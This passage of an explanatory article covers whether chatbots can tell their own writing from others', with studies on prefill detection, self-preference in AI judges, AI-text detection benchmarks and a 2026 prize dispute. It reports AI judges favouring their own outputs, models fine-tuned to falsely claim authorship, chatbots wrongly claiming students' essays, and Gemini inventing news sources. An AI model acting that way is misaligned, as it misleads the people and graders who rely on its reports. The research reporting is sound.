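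G. and Lindsey tested the model's reports separately from the drop in entropy, using *prefills*, which are words that a developer puts at the start of a chatbot's reply for it to continue. They asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its reply with "Haggis is". They then asked it whether someone had prefilled its answer. On five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had.

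They then replaced the model's stored activations for the original question with those for a question specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The swap worked even when made after the reply was finished, just before the verdict, so the model seems to decide by comparing what the question led it to expect with what the reply contains. The part of the swap related to entropy and surprise made no difference. The model's certainty about its own text and its report about that text apparently depend on different mechanisms. G. and Lindsey suggest this may be why perplexity had so little to do with Llama's claims in the earlier experiments.

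In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey had Claude read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". He asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word, and Claude usually called it an accident. But when he also added a direction for "bread" to Claude's activations for the earlier sentence, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

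Two controls make this result more convincing. Lindsey also tried adding a direction for an unrelated word, to check that the interference alone didn't produce the change. In the other control, he added the "bread" direction after the forced answer rather than before, and Claude still called the word an accident. The model must therefore have used its earlier activations in some way. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

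More recent models still miss much of the text falsely attributed to them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models replies they had not written about minor preferences, such as independent games over blockbusters. When such a reply contradicted its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as not its own between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on where the false text was inserted. It never misidentified a genuine reply, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%. With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of one type of tampering.

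Much of this detection depended on fairly superficial cues. Anthropic's models detected more false reasoning when another model had reworded it, which suggests they were responding to style. In records of programming work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in another model's messages. Wang and colleagues conclude that the results partly reflect such cues "rather than a deep notion of self-authorship".

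A model can't check earlier activations to tell whether it wrote an essay pasted into a new conversation. It computes new activations as it reads the essay, but these contain no trace of any earlier intention to write it.

### Training a model to recognise its text

Untrained models often have information they fail to use, so a little training might be enough to connect it to their answers. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 news articles, with the correct choice marked. Both models then identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time.

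St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models, using 100 prompts for each kind of writing. Training on one version of the task generally improved performance on the others. For example, a model trained to choose between two chatbot replies also got better at judging one reply at a time, and at recognising text placed in its own turns. Training on other kinds of writing helped less when the text was code, and sometimes made performance worse.

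They also trained models to give the wrong answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim it had written text by Qwen 30B, and Qwen learned to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. These false claims also carried over to new versions of the task. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to say "I wrote this" about another model's style as well as its own, so the ease with which a model learns to claim text is not evidence that it has learned anything about its own past.

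Other fine-tuning can damage recognition without targeting it. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on narrow collections of undesirable answers, including bad medical advice and risky financial tips. In all but one case, the models' ability to pick their own summaries out of a pair fell to about chance. Most of them also began giving inconsistent answers to "Who are you?", sometimes failing to name their developer. The training may have disrupted how the models represent themselves, or just made them worse at this sort of task. A company that updates its chatbot could unintentionally change how well the chatbot recognises its own essays.

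### Liking one's own text

A model that can recognise its own writing might also favour it. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own texts above others of equal quality. It matters wherever people use one model to grade another's work, and a teacher who marks essays with a chatbot relies on the same kind of judgment. Researchers can also use self-preference to study recognition without asking a model whether it wrote a text.

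In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was close to a straight line. To check that fine-tuning in general wasn't responsible, the researchers trained other copies of the models on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels, and those copies fell on the same line. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the other summary when it was falsely labelled as their own.

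The team suspects that recognition causes the preference but says that a correlation can't prove it. One reason for doubt is that the recognition and preference tasks look alike. The team had trained the models to print the number of their own summary, then showed them a similar pair of summaries and asked which was better. A model might just have kept printing the number of its own summary.

St. Amand and colleagues' judging test is less open to this objection because the judges had to rank several models' replies to 805 instructions. After training to recognise its own text, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own replies as much as 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. When GPT-OSS had learned to claim Qwen's text instead, it ranked Qwen's replies 1.14 places higher, so its preference followed the claim even when the claim was false. Llama 3.1 8B, however, usually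 ranked its own text lower after training.

In models without such training, self-preference is hard to separate from good judgment, because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison for questions that the judge got wrong. It compares how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for an equally wrong answer by another model of similar ability. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because a judge will make mistakes about any model's answer to a question it finds hard.

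Studies with controls of this sort find smaller effects, and their results differ on what remains. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes one comparison of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after such controls, but labelling the same answer as the judge's own or as another model's still changed its score.

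Familiar style could produce self-preference without recognition. A judge that favours predictable text will favour its own, along with similar text by others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing only texts that were about equally predictable to the judge. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, self-preference among the most predictable texts was still 1.48 for programming problems, but only 1.03 for medical questions. On programming in particular, self-preference was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. Models also tend to claim texts they rate highly, so this doesn't prove that recognition came before the preference.

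Evidence from related models suggests that style explains why models favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranking medical answers favoured those from their own model family about as much as their own. Their relatives shouldn't have benefited this much if the preference depended on a model recognising its exact self. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias instead of increasing it.

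Changing a model's style also changes its preferences. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models rated their own summaries well above others', and fine-tuning on human writing reduced this more than fine-tuning on AI writing did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that self-preference shrank but did not vanish in a Llama and a Qwen model after both had trained on the same conversations. The shared training would have made their answers more alike, leaving each model less of a distinctive style to favour.

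### Authorship or familiar style

People can also recognise their own writing by its style. Someone who finds an unsigned letter in an attic may be sure from the phrasing that she wrote it, even if she doesn't remember writing it. A model that could reliably do the same would have useful evidence of authorship. But the models' claims follow style even when it is misleading about who wrote the text.

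Asvin G.'s experiment with characters separates a model's weights from the character it is playing. As its ordinary self, Llama denied writing the pirate's summaries, but when told it was a pirate, it usually claimed them. As the pirate, it also gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, while as the dragon it gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. All the texts came from one set of weights, so if the question was whether a copy of the same model wrote them, the right answer was always yes. "Me" seems to have meant the character the model was playing when it answered.

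Asvin G. has a tentative explanation for this. A model playing a distinctive character may be comparing two possibilities, that the character wrote the text or that the ordinary assistant did, and claiming the text if the character predicts it better. For a text x, this comparison is

log q(x | character) − log q(x | assistant),

where q is the probability that the model gives to the text in each role. A pirate would then claim a dragon's summary because neither sounds like a chatbot. When Asvin G. tried 22 other characters in place of the assistant as the standard of comparison, none worked as well across the distinctive characters. The evidence is still correlational, and the ordinary assistant seems to have no such standard for judging its own text.

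The strongest evidence for a signal more specific than a chatbot's usual manner comes from G. and Lindsey. They told five different models to write as pirates, then had each model read all five models' replies while still in character. Each model's predictions still had lower entropy on its own replies than on the others', so something particular to each model had survived the change of voice. This kind of signal could identify a copy of the same model, but G. and Lindsey measured it in the models' predictions, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can use it to tell reliably whether it wrote a pasted text.

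For now, when a chatbot says it wrote a pasted essay, its answer is better understood as a judgment that the essay sounds like the assistant. That could mislead a teacher in either direction. A student who writes in a cheerful, helpful tone may sound like a chatbot, and a chatbot asked to write in an unusual voice may later deny writing the essay. The voice would have to be quite unusual, though. When Llama wrote as a teenager, its summaries were in the group that the ordinary assistant tended to say it had written.

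## Asking whether any AI wrote the text

In May 2026, three years after Mumm's email, Sigrid Rausing, the publisher of the literary magazine Granta, asked Claude whether any AI had written a short story she was unsure of. Mumm had wanted to know whether ChatGPT in particular wrote his students' essays. By the end of 2026, the best models could answer Rausing's kind of question about as well as specialised detectors, but nobody had shown that they could answer Mumm's equally well.

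### The dispute over "The Serpent in the Grove"

On 12 May Granta published the five regional winners of that year's Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which judges had picked from 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old writer from Trinidad. In the story, a man falls for another woman and tries and fails to kill his wife. One judge called the language "sublime". Many readers disagreed, and KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* listed some of the lines they objected to, including "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink".

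Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, ran the story through Pangram, a commercial program trained to detect AI text. He then posted that a "100% AI generated story" had won the regional prize, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’ wins Commonwealth Short* (2026). Pangram also flagged two of the other four winners, one only in part. The writer of the partly flagged story denied using AI.

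Rausing then announced that Granta had put the question to Claude. AP (2026) quoted its conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". According to NDTV's *The Curious Case Of An Award-Winning Story That Is Likely AI-Written* (2026), Claude also wrote that some unusually specific passages seemed human, and that AI might have been used to "elaborate around" a core that a person had written. "Not produced unaided" would be true both of a story that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request and of one that a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

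Rausing wrote that the judges might have given a prize to AI plagiarism, but she did not accuse Nazir and added that "perhaps we never will know". She also called AI the most efficient tool, beyond human hunches, for revealing AI writing. Critics ridiculed her for relying on it, arguing that a language model was the wrong thing to ask and that a leading publisher should have known this.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spoke at length to all five winners and examined their drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. It had not put the entries through detectors because it was worried about consent and artistic ownership with unpublished work, and it later added that detectors produce inconsistent results. On 22 June its director-general, Razmi Farook, announced that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". About a week later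 Nazir won the overall prize of £5,000.

Nazir has denied using AI. He told The Observer that a chronic health condition makes it hard for him to write at a desk, so he dictates to his phone and then makes light edits with a keyboard. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he said in the video announcing the prize that he went through six or seven drafts, working on a few lines at a time and polishing each line before starting the next.

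The foundation cleared the story based on evidence of how Nazir wrote it, whereas Pangram and Claude had judged only the finished text. Granta has stopped publishing the prize's winners. In October, Kejera (2026) objected in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English. Press reports conflict about what Pangram found in earlier years. NDTV wrote that Pangram had flagged the overall winner of 2025, but The Indian Express cited a Pangram scientist as saying that it had flagged no earlier winner.

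Desai and colleagues open their November 2026 paper with this case and defend Rausing, writing that Granta "was not naive, but just a few months early".

### From guessing to detecting

Early evidence supported the scepticism of Rausing's critics. Desai and colleagues cite Bhattacharjee and Liu's 2024 paper, "Can ChatGPT detect AI-generated text?", and a 2025 paper by Russell and others for the finding that chatbots tended to favour one label whatever the text and did worse than trained detectors. The GPT-4 Turbo test described earlier, in which the model labelled most human writing as AI, fits that pattern.

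A small experiment in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, by the blogger n8programs, shows how quickly models got better at recognising AI-written text. The blogger gave a series of models the same 100 texts, switched reasoning off where possible, and allowed only a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 49% of the time and GPT-4 52%. By the middle of 2025, GPT-4.1 reached 71% and Claude Opus 4 reached 69%, and by early 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were above 90%. With only 100 texts, a score near 50% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but that is much smaller than the overall rise of about 40 points.

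In September 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published a comparison of language models and commercial AI-text detectors on private writing samples. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with the detectors. Because the samples were private, the models can't have seen them or their labels in training.

### Seventy-two models and one prompt

The test by Desai and colleagues is much larger. They pooled 36,427 usable documents from 24 public datasets of student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, web pages and academic writing. One dataset comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) by Jabarian and Imas, two economists who declare no financial interest in the subject. Ten models judged the whole collection, and all 72 models in the test judged a sample of 860 documents. Thirteen companies released the 72 models between July 2024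 and November 2026.

Each model saw one document at a time, with no web access, no other tools and no examples of correct answers (a *zero-shot* prompt). The prompt asked for separate judgments of the document's *prose*, meaning the words, and its *ideas*, meaning what the author had decided to say. For each judgment, the model had to list and quote the features it noticed, explain whether each one suggested AI or human authorship and how strongly, and name the deciding factor. It then estimated AI's share from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a verdict of "AI".

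Separating prose from ideas gives four kinds of document: fully human, fully AI, a person's ideas in AI prose, and AI's ideas in a person's prose. Accuracy is the plain average of the four rates,

A = ¼(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄),

so each kind counts equally even though the collection has 16,149 fully AI documents and only 50 in which people retold an AI's plot in their own words. One document in that last group therefore moves the average by half a percentage point.

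GPT-4o, released in August 2024, got both labels right 27% of the time on the sample, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, got both right 59% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, did so 91% of the time. Across the 61 models with an available general capability score, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.94. Models seem to have become good at this mainly by becoming more capable in general.

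Press reports don't name the version of Claude that Rausing used. Claude Opus 4.7, available since April, gave the right prose label to 84% of the sample, compared with 92% for Fable 5.2. A method that is wrong about one document in six can still be informative, but Rausing couldn't have known that figure in May. An average over 860 documents also can't settle whether Claude was right about one story.

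### Close to the best trained detector

The table gives the share of documents whose prose each system labelled correctly in the full collection.

| System | Human text | Fully AI text | Human ideas in AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.9% | 89.5% | 52.3% |
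| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81.8% | 91.1% | 68.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 95.8% | 56.0% | 25.8% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | not scored |

Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's strongest models, caught 97% of the fully AI texts, as did Pangram. Of 9,687 human-written texts in English, Carbon wrongly labelled one as AI, Pangram none, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about ten each. Desai and colleagues warn against ranking systems on so few errors. A single error in 9,687 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.06%.

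The researchers arrived at those 9,687 texts by leaving out 2,002 other human documents, including everything not in English, because some looked like machine translations and some old web pages had AI-written summaries attached. Carbon's score of 99.7% on all the human documents means it labelled roughly 35 of them as AI, and almost all of these were among those left out. The exclusion is sensible, since a machine-translated page isn't clearly human writing, but it means the figure of one in 9,687 shouldn't be applied to an essay in Spanish or Hindi.

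The collection includes 657 essays by people learning English, which bears on Kejera's complaint about bias. The best models produced so few false positives overall that they can't have mislabelled these essays at anywhere near the rates that gave older detectors a bad reputation. The same can't be concluded about literary fiction from Trinidad, which the study doesn't report on separately.

The models may also have seen the documents in the public datasets during training. Desai and colleagues therefore tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories written after both models' training data ended, including 50 that human authors had published in 20 venues that October. This test is the closest of theirs to Granta's problem. Opus 5.5 labelled the prose correctly 98.7% of the time and Sol 96.5%, both slightly below their scores on the older fiction.

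Two of the paper's twelve authors have an obvious interest in the comparison, since Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs and John Wieting at Google DeepMind. Pangram Labs also gave the project free credits, and a Google programme supported another author. But it is hard to see what Pangram gains from the main finding, since Sol costs $27 per thousand documents at standard prices and Pangram costs $376.

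A chatbot that matches Pangram also shares the general limits of detectors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three leading models imitate particular bloggers, novelists and scientists, then tested three trained detectors, including an earlier version of Pangram. The detectors caught plain AI text almost perfectly but missed up to one in five of the imitations, and between 24% and 29% of those in scientific writing, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The 24 datasets include passages from this experiment, but these make up only about 2% of the documents, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well chatbots detect deliberate imitation.

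### Polished drafts, new articles and plain questions

The models did worst on text that a person had written and an AI had then rewritten or polished. Even Opus 5.5 and Carbon labelled nearly a fifth of these documents as human prose. This is partly because the researchers counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. In one dataset, the lightest level of editing changed a median of 2% of the words, and a reader could reasonably call such a text human. The researchers did not score Pangram on these documents because it applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing.

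Claude's answer about Nazir's story falls in this region. If Claude was right that the story was not "unaided", the aid could have been anything from a spelling check to a whole draft, and detection is weakest at telling these apart.

New writing is also harder to judge. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, after every model in this test had been released. Nobody knew for certain who had written them, so the reference was Pangram's verdict, which attributed 188 to AI and 812 to people. Of those 812, Carbon labelled 0.5% as AI, Fable 5.2 labelled 1.8% and Opus 5.5 labelled 3.4%. The highest rate among the leading closed models was 5%. These may not all be mistakes, because Pangram could have missed articles by very recent models. Carbon also labelled as human more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram had attributed to AI.

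Models that anyone can download still perform worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 20.6% of the 812 articles as AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the sample of 860 documents, got both labels right 63% of the time. Small closed models also do badly. Flash-Lite, for example, called 18% of human texts AI, as the table shows. Someone who asks a chatbot may be using any of these models, and chatbot apps don't always make clear which one is answering.

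Dates can mislead a model as well. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before chatbots existed as proof that a text was human. When it used this argument about a human text that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Dates mattered little for most documents. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon changed their verdicts no more often than when they read the same document twice. Changing the dates switched 18 of DeepSeek's verdicts on prose and 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI.

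A teacher or publisher is unlikely to use the researchers' long prompt. The researchers also compared it with a bare question, using Sol and about 5,500 documents. The bare question did almost as well on prose, at 88.3% against 89.8%, but much worse on ideas. With the bare question, Sol wrongly credited AI with the ideas in 22.9% of the documents where a person had supplied them, compared with 2.2% with the full prompt. So a user who asks a strong model "did AI write this?" in plain words may get a good judgment of the prose, but the answer to "did AI come up with this?" needs more care.

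With the long prompt, the model also explains its judgment, which a plain detector can't do. Given a fable about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 attributed 90% of the ideas to AI, because of the stock choices and the moral spelled out at the end, but only 10% of the prose, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". A person had retold an AI's plot, so both judgments were right. But any competent editor would have corrected that phrase, removing some of the evidence that a person wrote the story. Granta's editors had copy-edited the prize winners before publishing them.

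Different models mostly cite the same evidence. When the researchers compared the models' explanations in pairs, the two models gave the same prose verdict for 96% or 97% of the documents, and roughly three quarters or more of the features they cited matched. They agreed less about which feature was decisive. A reader can check the features an explanation cites, but the explanation is not a record of the calculation that produced the verdict.

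### Naming the company

A model that can tell AI writing from human writing might also be able to identify which company's AI wrote a text. As mentioned in the section on pair tests, the best models of late 2026 do this very well for three companies, but the full results are more uneven. In that test, by Desai and colleagues, 34 models each wrote from the same 75 prompts, producing 2,542 texts, and five models acted as judges.

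| Judge | Right company: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Right company: eight others | Right company: judge's own | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 95.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 94.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0% |

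Sol is among the best at judging whether an AI wrote a text, but among the worst at identifying which company's AI wrote it. It answered OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text, so its 82.7% on OpenAI's texts partly reflects how often it names OpenAI. The same problem undermined the earlier single-text results, where a high rate of yes answers could look like real recognition.

The three good judges describe each company's style in similar terms. They say GPT models hedge their claims, often use aphorisms and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models treat opposing views charitably, use dry humour and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models use many adjectives and clichés, and invent sources and quotations in their news articles. Some of the most specific clues are typographical. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash because the text mixed curly and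 straight apostrophes, and noted that the style alone could have fitted several models. Retyping the story or running it through a program that tidies punctuation would remove that clue.

Fable 5.2 scored high on three companies' texts, but its answer "Anthropic" was still unreliable. It named Anthropic for 297 of the 299 texts by Claude models, but also for roughly 285 texts by other companies' models. It was right 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". These percentages depend on the mix of texts. Of the 34 models that wrote the texts, 21 came from the eight other companies. In a school where students use only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Fable 5.2 would almost never be wrong, but a teacher rarely knows the mix.

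Many of the errors involved texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot's, but none of K3's. All three good judges attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude, and they did the same with texts by Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 were mostly attributed to OpenAI.

There are two plausible explanations. The newer models may have picked up Claude's style through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot and Zhipu of doing this with Claude. Or the judges may fall back on a famous name when they don't recognise a text. Desai and colleagues compared the features that the judges cited. For most misattributed texts, the judges mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were falling back on a famous name. For texts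 by K3 and GLM-5.3, the judges did cite those traits, including the dry wit, and far more often than for earlier models from the same companies. A statistical analysis of style that didn't involve the judges found the same shift. If one model's habits can pass to another company's model, even a judge that knew Claude's style perfectly couldn't be sure from the style that Claude wrote a text.

### A model's own texts

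Models rarely identify the exact version of the model that wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named the right version for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 was right about 64% of the texts by the three older models and one of the 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. When they were wrong, both usually named an older model from the same company.

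The likely reason is that a model learns what GPT or Claude writing looks like from examples in its training data, and examples of a particular version accumulate only after its release. The same paper found strong signs that exposure matters when it asked models to name *human* authors. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It was right 76% of the time when it rated the reviewer's name as very familiar, and 0% of the time when it rated the name as completely unfamiliar.

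A model's training data are collected before anyone has used the finished model, so they can contain plenty of text by its predecessors but little or none of its own. Post-training does involve a model's own replies, though usually from earlier stages of its development. On this account, a model should recognise its predecessors' writing better than its own.

The results for individual writers fit this pattern. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 224 of 225 texts by three older Claude models, but for only 62 of its own 74. Sol named OpenAI for 72 of 75 texts by each of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but for only 53 of its own 75. Exposure may not fully explain this, since Fable 5.2 and Argon were also less accurate on Opus 5.5's texts than on those of any other Claude model. But Fable 5.2 missed only two of those texts and Argon three, whereas Opus 5.5 missed twelve. Fable 5.2 was not tested on its own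 writing, because it was not among the 34 writers.

In the separate test on new stories, Opus 5.5 and Sol both scored Sol's stories higher than Opus's. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models' ability to detect AI text depended little on recognising their own writing.

### From "an AI wrote this" to "I wrote this"

Suppose Opus 5.5 answered the question "did you write this?" by saying yes whenever it thought a text was by one of Anthropic's models. Nobody has reported that it does, but the figures above show how such a rule would perform. It would claim 84% of its own texts. Tested against human writing, it would look superb, with a balanced accuracy of just over 90%, because it hardly ever mistakes a person for an AI. Tested against the three older Claude models, it would claim 84% of its own texts and 99.6% of theirs. Its balanced accuracy would be

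½(0.838 + 0.004) ≈ 42%,

which is worse than guessing. The model's knowledge of style would be the same in both tests. It is excellent evidence about whether an AI wrote the text, good evidence about which of three companies made that AI, and no help in separating one Claude from another.

A more cautious model could say yes only if it recognised its exact version, but it would then deny writing almost all of its own text, since models almost never name a recent version correctly. A model may also avoid claiming authorship even if it knows a lot about style, as GPT-5 may have done with its own code. Desai and colleagues did not ask their models the question in this form, so it is unknown how the best models of late 2026 would answer it.

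Part of this gap may narrow as examples of a version's writing spread across the web. Later models should then get better at naming that version, as they already have with models from before mid-2025. This would let next year's Claude recognise text by this year's, which would be useful to an investigator but isn't self-recognition. A company could also train a model on labelled examples of the model's own finished writing, and the fine-tuning experiments on weaker models suggest that this would help.

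Even a model that identified the version perfectly could not answer Mumm's question, because the version does not show which conversation an essay came from.

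## What a chatbot's answer is worth as evidence against a writer

Suppose a teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot, asks about its authorship and gets a yes. How much the yes should count against the student depends on how often the chatbot says yes to AI-written essays compared with human-written ones. The comparison is called the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(yes | AI-written) / P(yes | human-written)

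If the ratio is 1, a yes is equally likely whether AI or a person wrote the essay, so it is not evidence of either. If the ratio is 10, a yes is ten times as likely when AI wrote the essay as when a person did.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine this with what the teacher believed beforehand. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The rule is

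odds after the answer = odds before the answer × LR,

and odds of O convert back to a probability of O/(1 + O).

### From 20% to 24%, or to 98%

Suppose that 20% of the essays in a course are AI-written and the teacher knows nothing else about this one. Barkhordar and Thapa measured yes-rates for Grok 4 Fast of 89% on its own code and 72% on other models' code. As an illustration only, we can apply these rates to AI and human essays. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 0.89/0.72, or 1.24. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.31, and the probability from 20% to about 24%.

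If 200 of a thousand essays were AI-written, this chatbot would say yes to 178 of them and to 576 of the 800 human-written ones. About three quarters of its yes answers would be about honest students. The teacher would learn more from a no, because this chatbot says no so rarely. A no would lower the probability that an essay was AI-written from 20% to about 9%.

By comparison, a method that catches 97% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones has a ratio of 194, which raises the odds to 48.5 and the probability to about 98%. Both rates are realistic for the best models of late 2026. Desai and colleagues measured them in tests of Gemini 4 Carbon, though on different sets of texts. The 0.5% is the more cautious of two estimates of how often the model wrongly flags human writing.

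A weaker language model can be almost useless for the same job. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, on abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015 and on versions that Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten or written from scratch. GPT-5 Nano labelled 64.9% of Gemini's versions as AI-written, but also 46.7% of the originals.

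| Method | Flags AI-written text | Flags human-written text | LR | Probability after a flag, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that always says yes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| A chatbot with Grok's yes-rates on code | 89% | 72% | 1.24 | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano on old abstracts | 64.9% | 46.7% | 1.39 | 26% |
| One of the best models of late 2026 | 97% | 0.5% | 194 | 98% |

The result also depends on the starting figure of 20%, which varies a lot between groups of writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025 the commercial detector GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme had banned AI. If half of all essays are AI-written, the chatbot's yes raises the probability that an essay is AI-written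 from 50% to 55%. If only 2% are, even a flag from the 97% method raises it to 80%, so one flagged student in five would be innocent.

### Asking twice

The Texas instructor gave a zero only when ChatGPT had twice answered that it wrote the student's work. If the answers were independent, each yes would multiply the odds that the work was AI-written by 1.24, and two would raise the probability from 20% to 28%. Reaching 95% would take 21 yeses in a row, which fewer than one in ten AI-written essays would get.

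The answers aren't independent, though, because the same model is reading the same essay. The ratio for two yeses is

LR × P(second yes | first yes, AI-written) / P(second yes | first yes, human-written).

If the chatbot says yes to an honest student's essay because the essay is formal and tidy, it will probably say yes again when asked a second time, since the essay hasn't changed. If the chatbot always repeats its first answer, both probabilities in the fraction are 1, and the second yes adds no evidence.

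Different programs can also make the same errors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which seven detectors were tested on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. A student whose essay was flagged by all seven would have looked guilty, but the detectors were probably all reacting to the same plain vocabulary.

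A teacher's suspicion and a chatbot's answer can be wrong for the same reason. YourTango reported on a student whose teacher found his answers "almost too well done", asked ChatGPT if it had written them, and accused him of cheating after it said yes. The story rests on the student's Reddit post, so it is much less well documented than the Texas case. If it happened as he described, the teacher may have counted the same evidence twice, because models tend to identify texts they rate highly as their own, and the quality that made the teacher suspicious could also have produced the yes. Accusations like this are usually made in private emails, so the published ones are a poor guide to how common they are.

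### Trying the question on human writing

The easiest way to test a chatbot's answers is to ask it about texts that people certainly wrote. The share it wrongly flags as AI-written is its false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is the share of AI-written essays it flags divided by the false-positive rate, so it is at most 1 divided by that rate. With a false-positive rate of 72%, the limit is 1.39. A yes from that chatbot could raise a 20% probability that an essay was AI-written to at most 26%, even if the chatbot flagged every AI-written essay.

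A teacher can test in a few minutes whether a chatbot claims human writing as its own, using essays that predate ChatGPT. A chatbot that wrongly claims 72% of human essays would claim at least one of three old essays about 98% of the time. The teacher's own writing also works, and using it avoids a legal risk. *I Don't Allow ChatGPT in Assignments*, a guide from the San José State University library, warns that giving student work to some outside websites may violate FERPA, the US law on student privacy. In *‘I did write that text’*, Blunt reports asking ChatGPT about Blunt's own writing and getting the reply "Yes, I did write that text as well."

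Passing the check is less informative than failing it. If a chatbot correctly disclaims twenty old essays, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, even if the chatbot recognised 97% of the texts it wrote, a yes would raise a 20% probability that it wrote the essay to only about 64%. The old essays should also be similar to the one in question, since a chatbot that is right about personal essays may be wrong about lab reports.

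### What a correct flag leaves open

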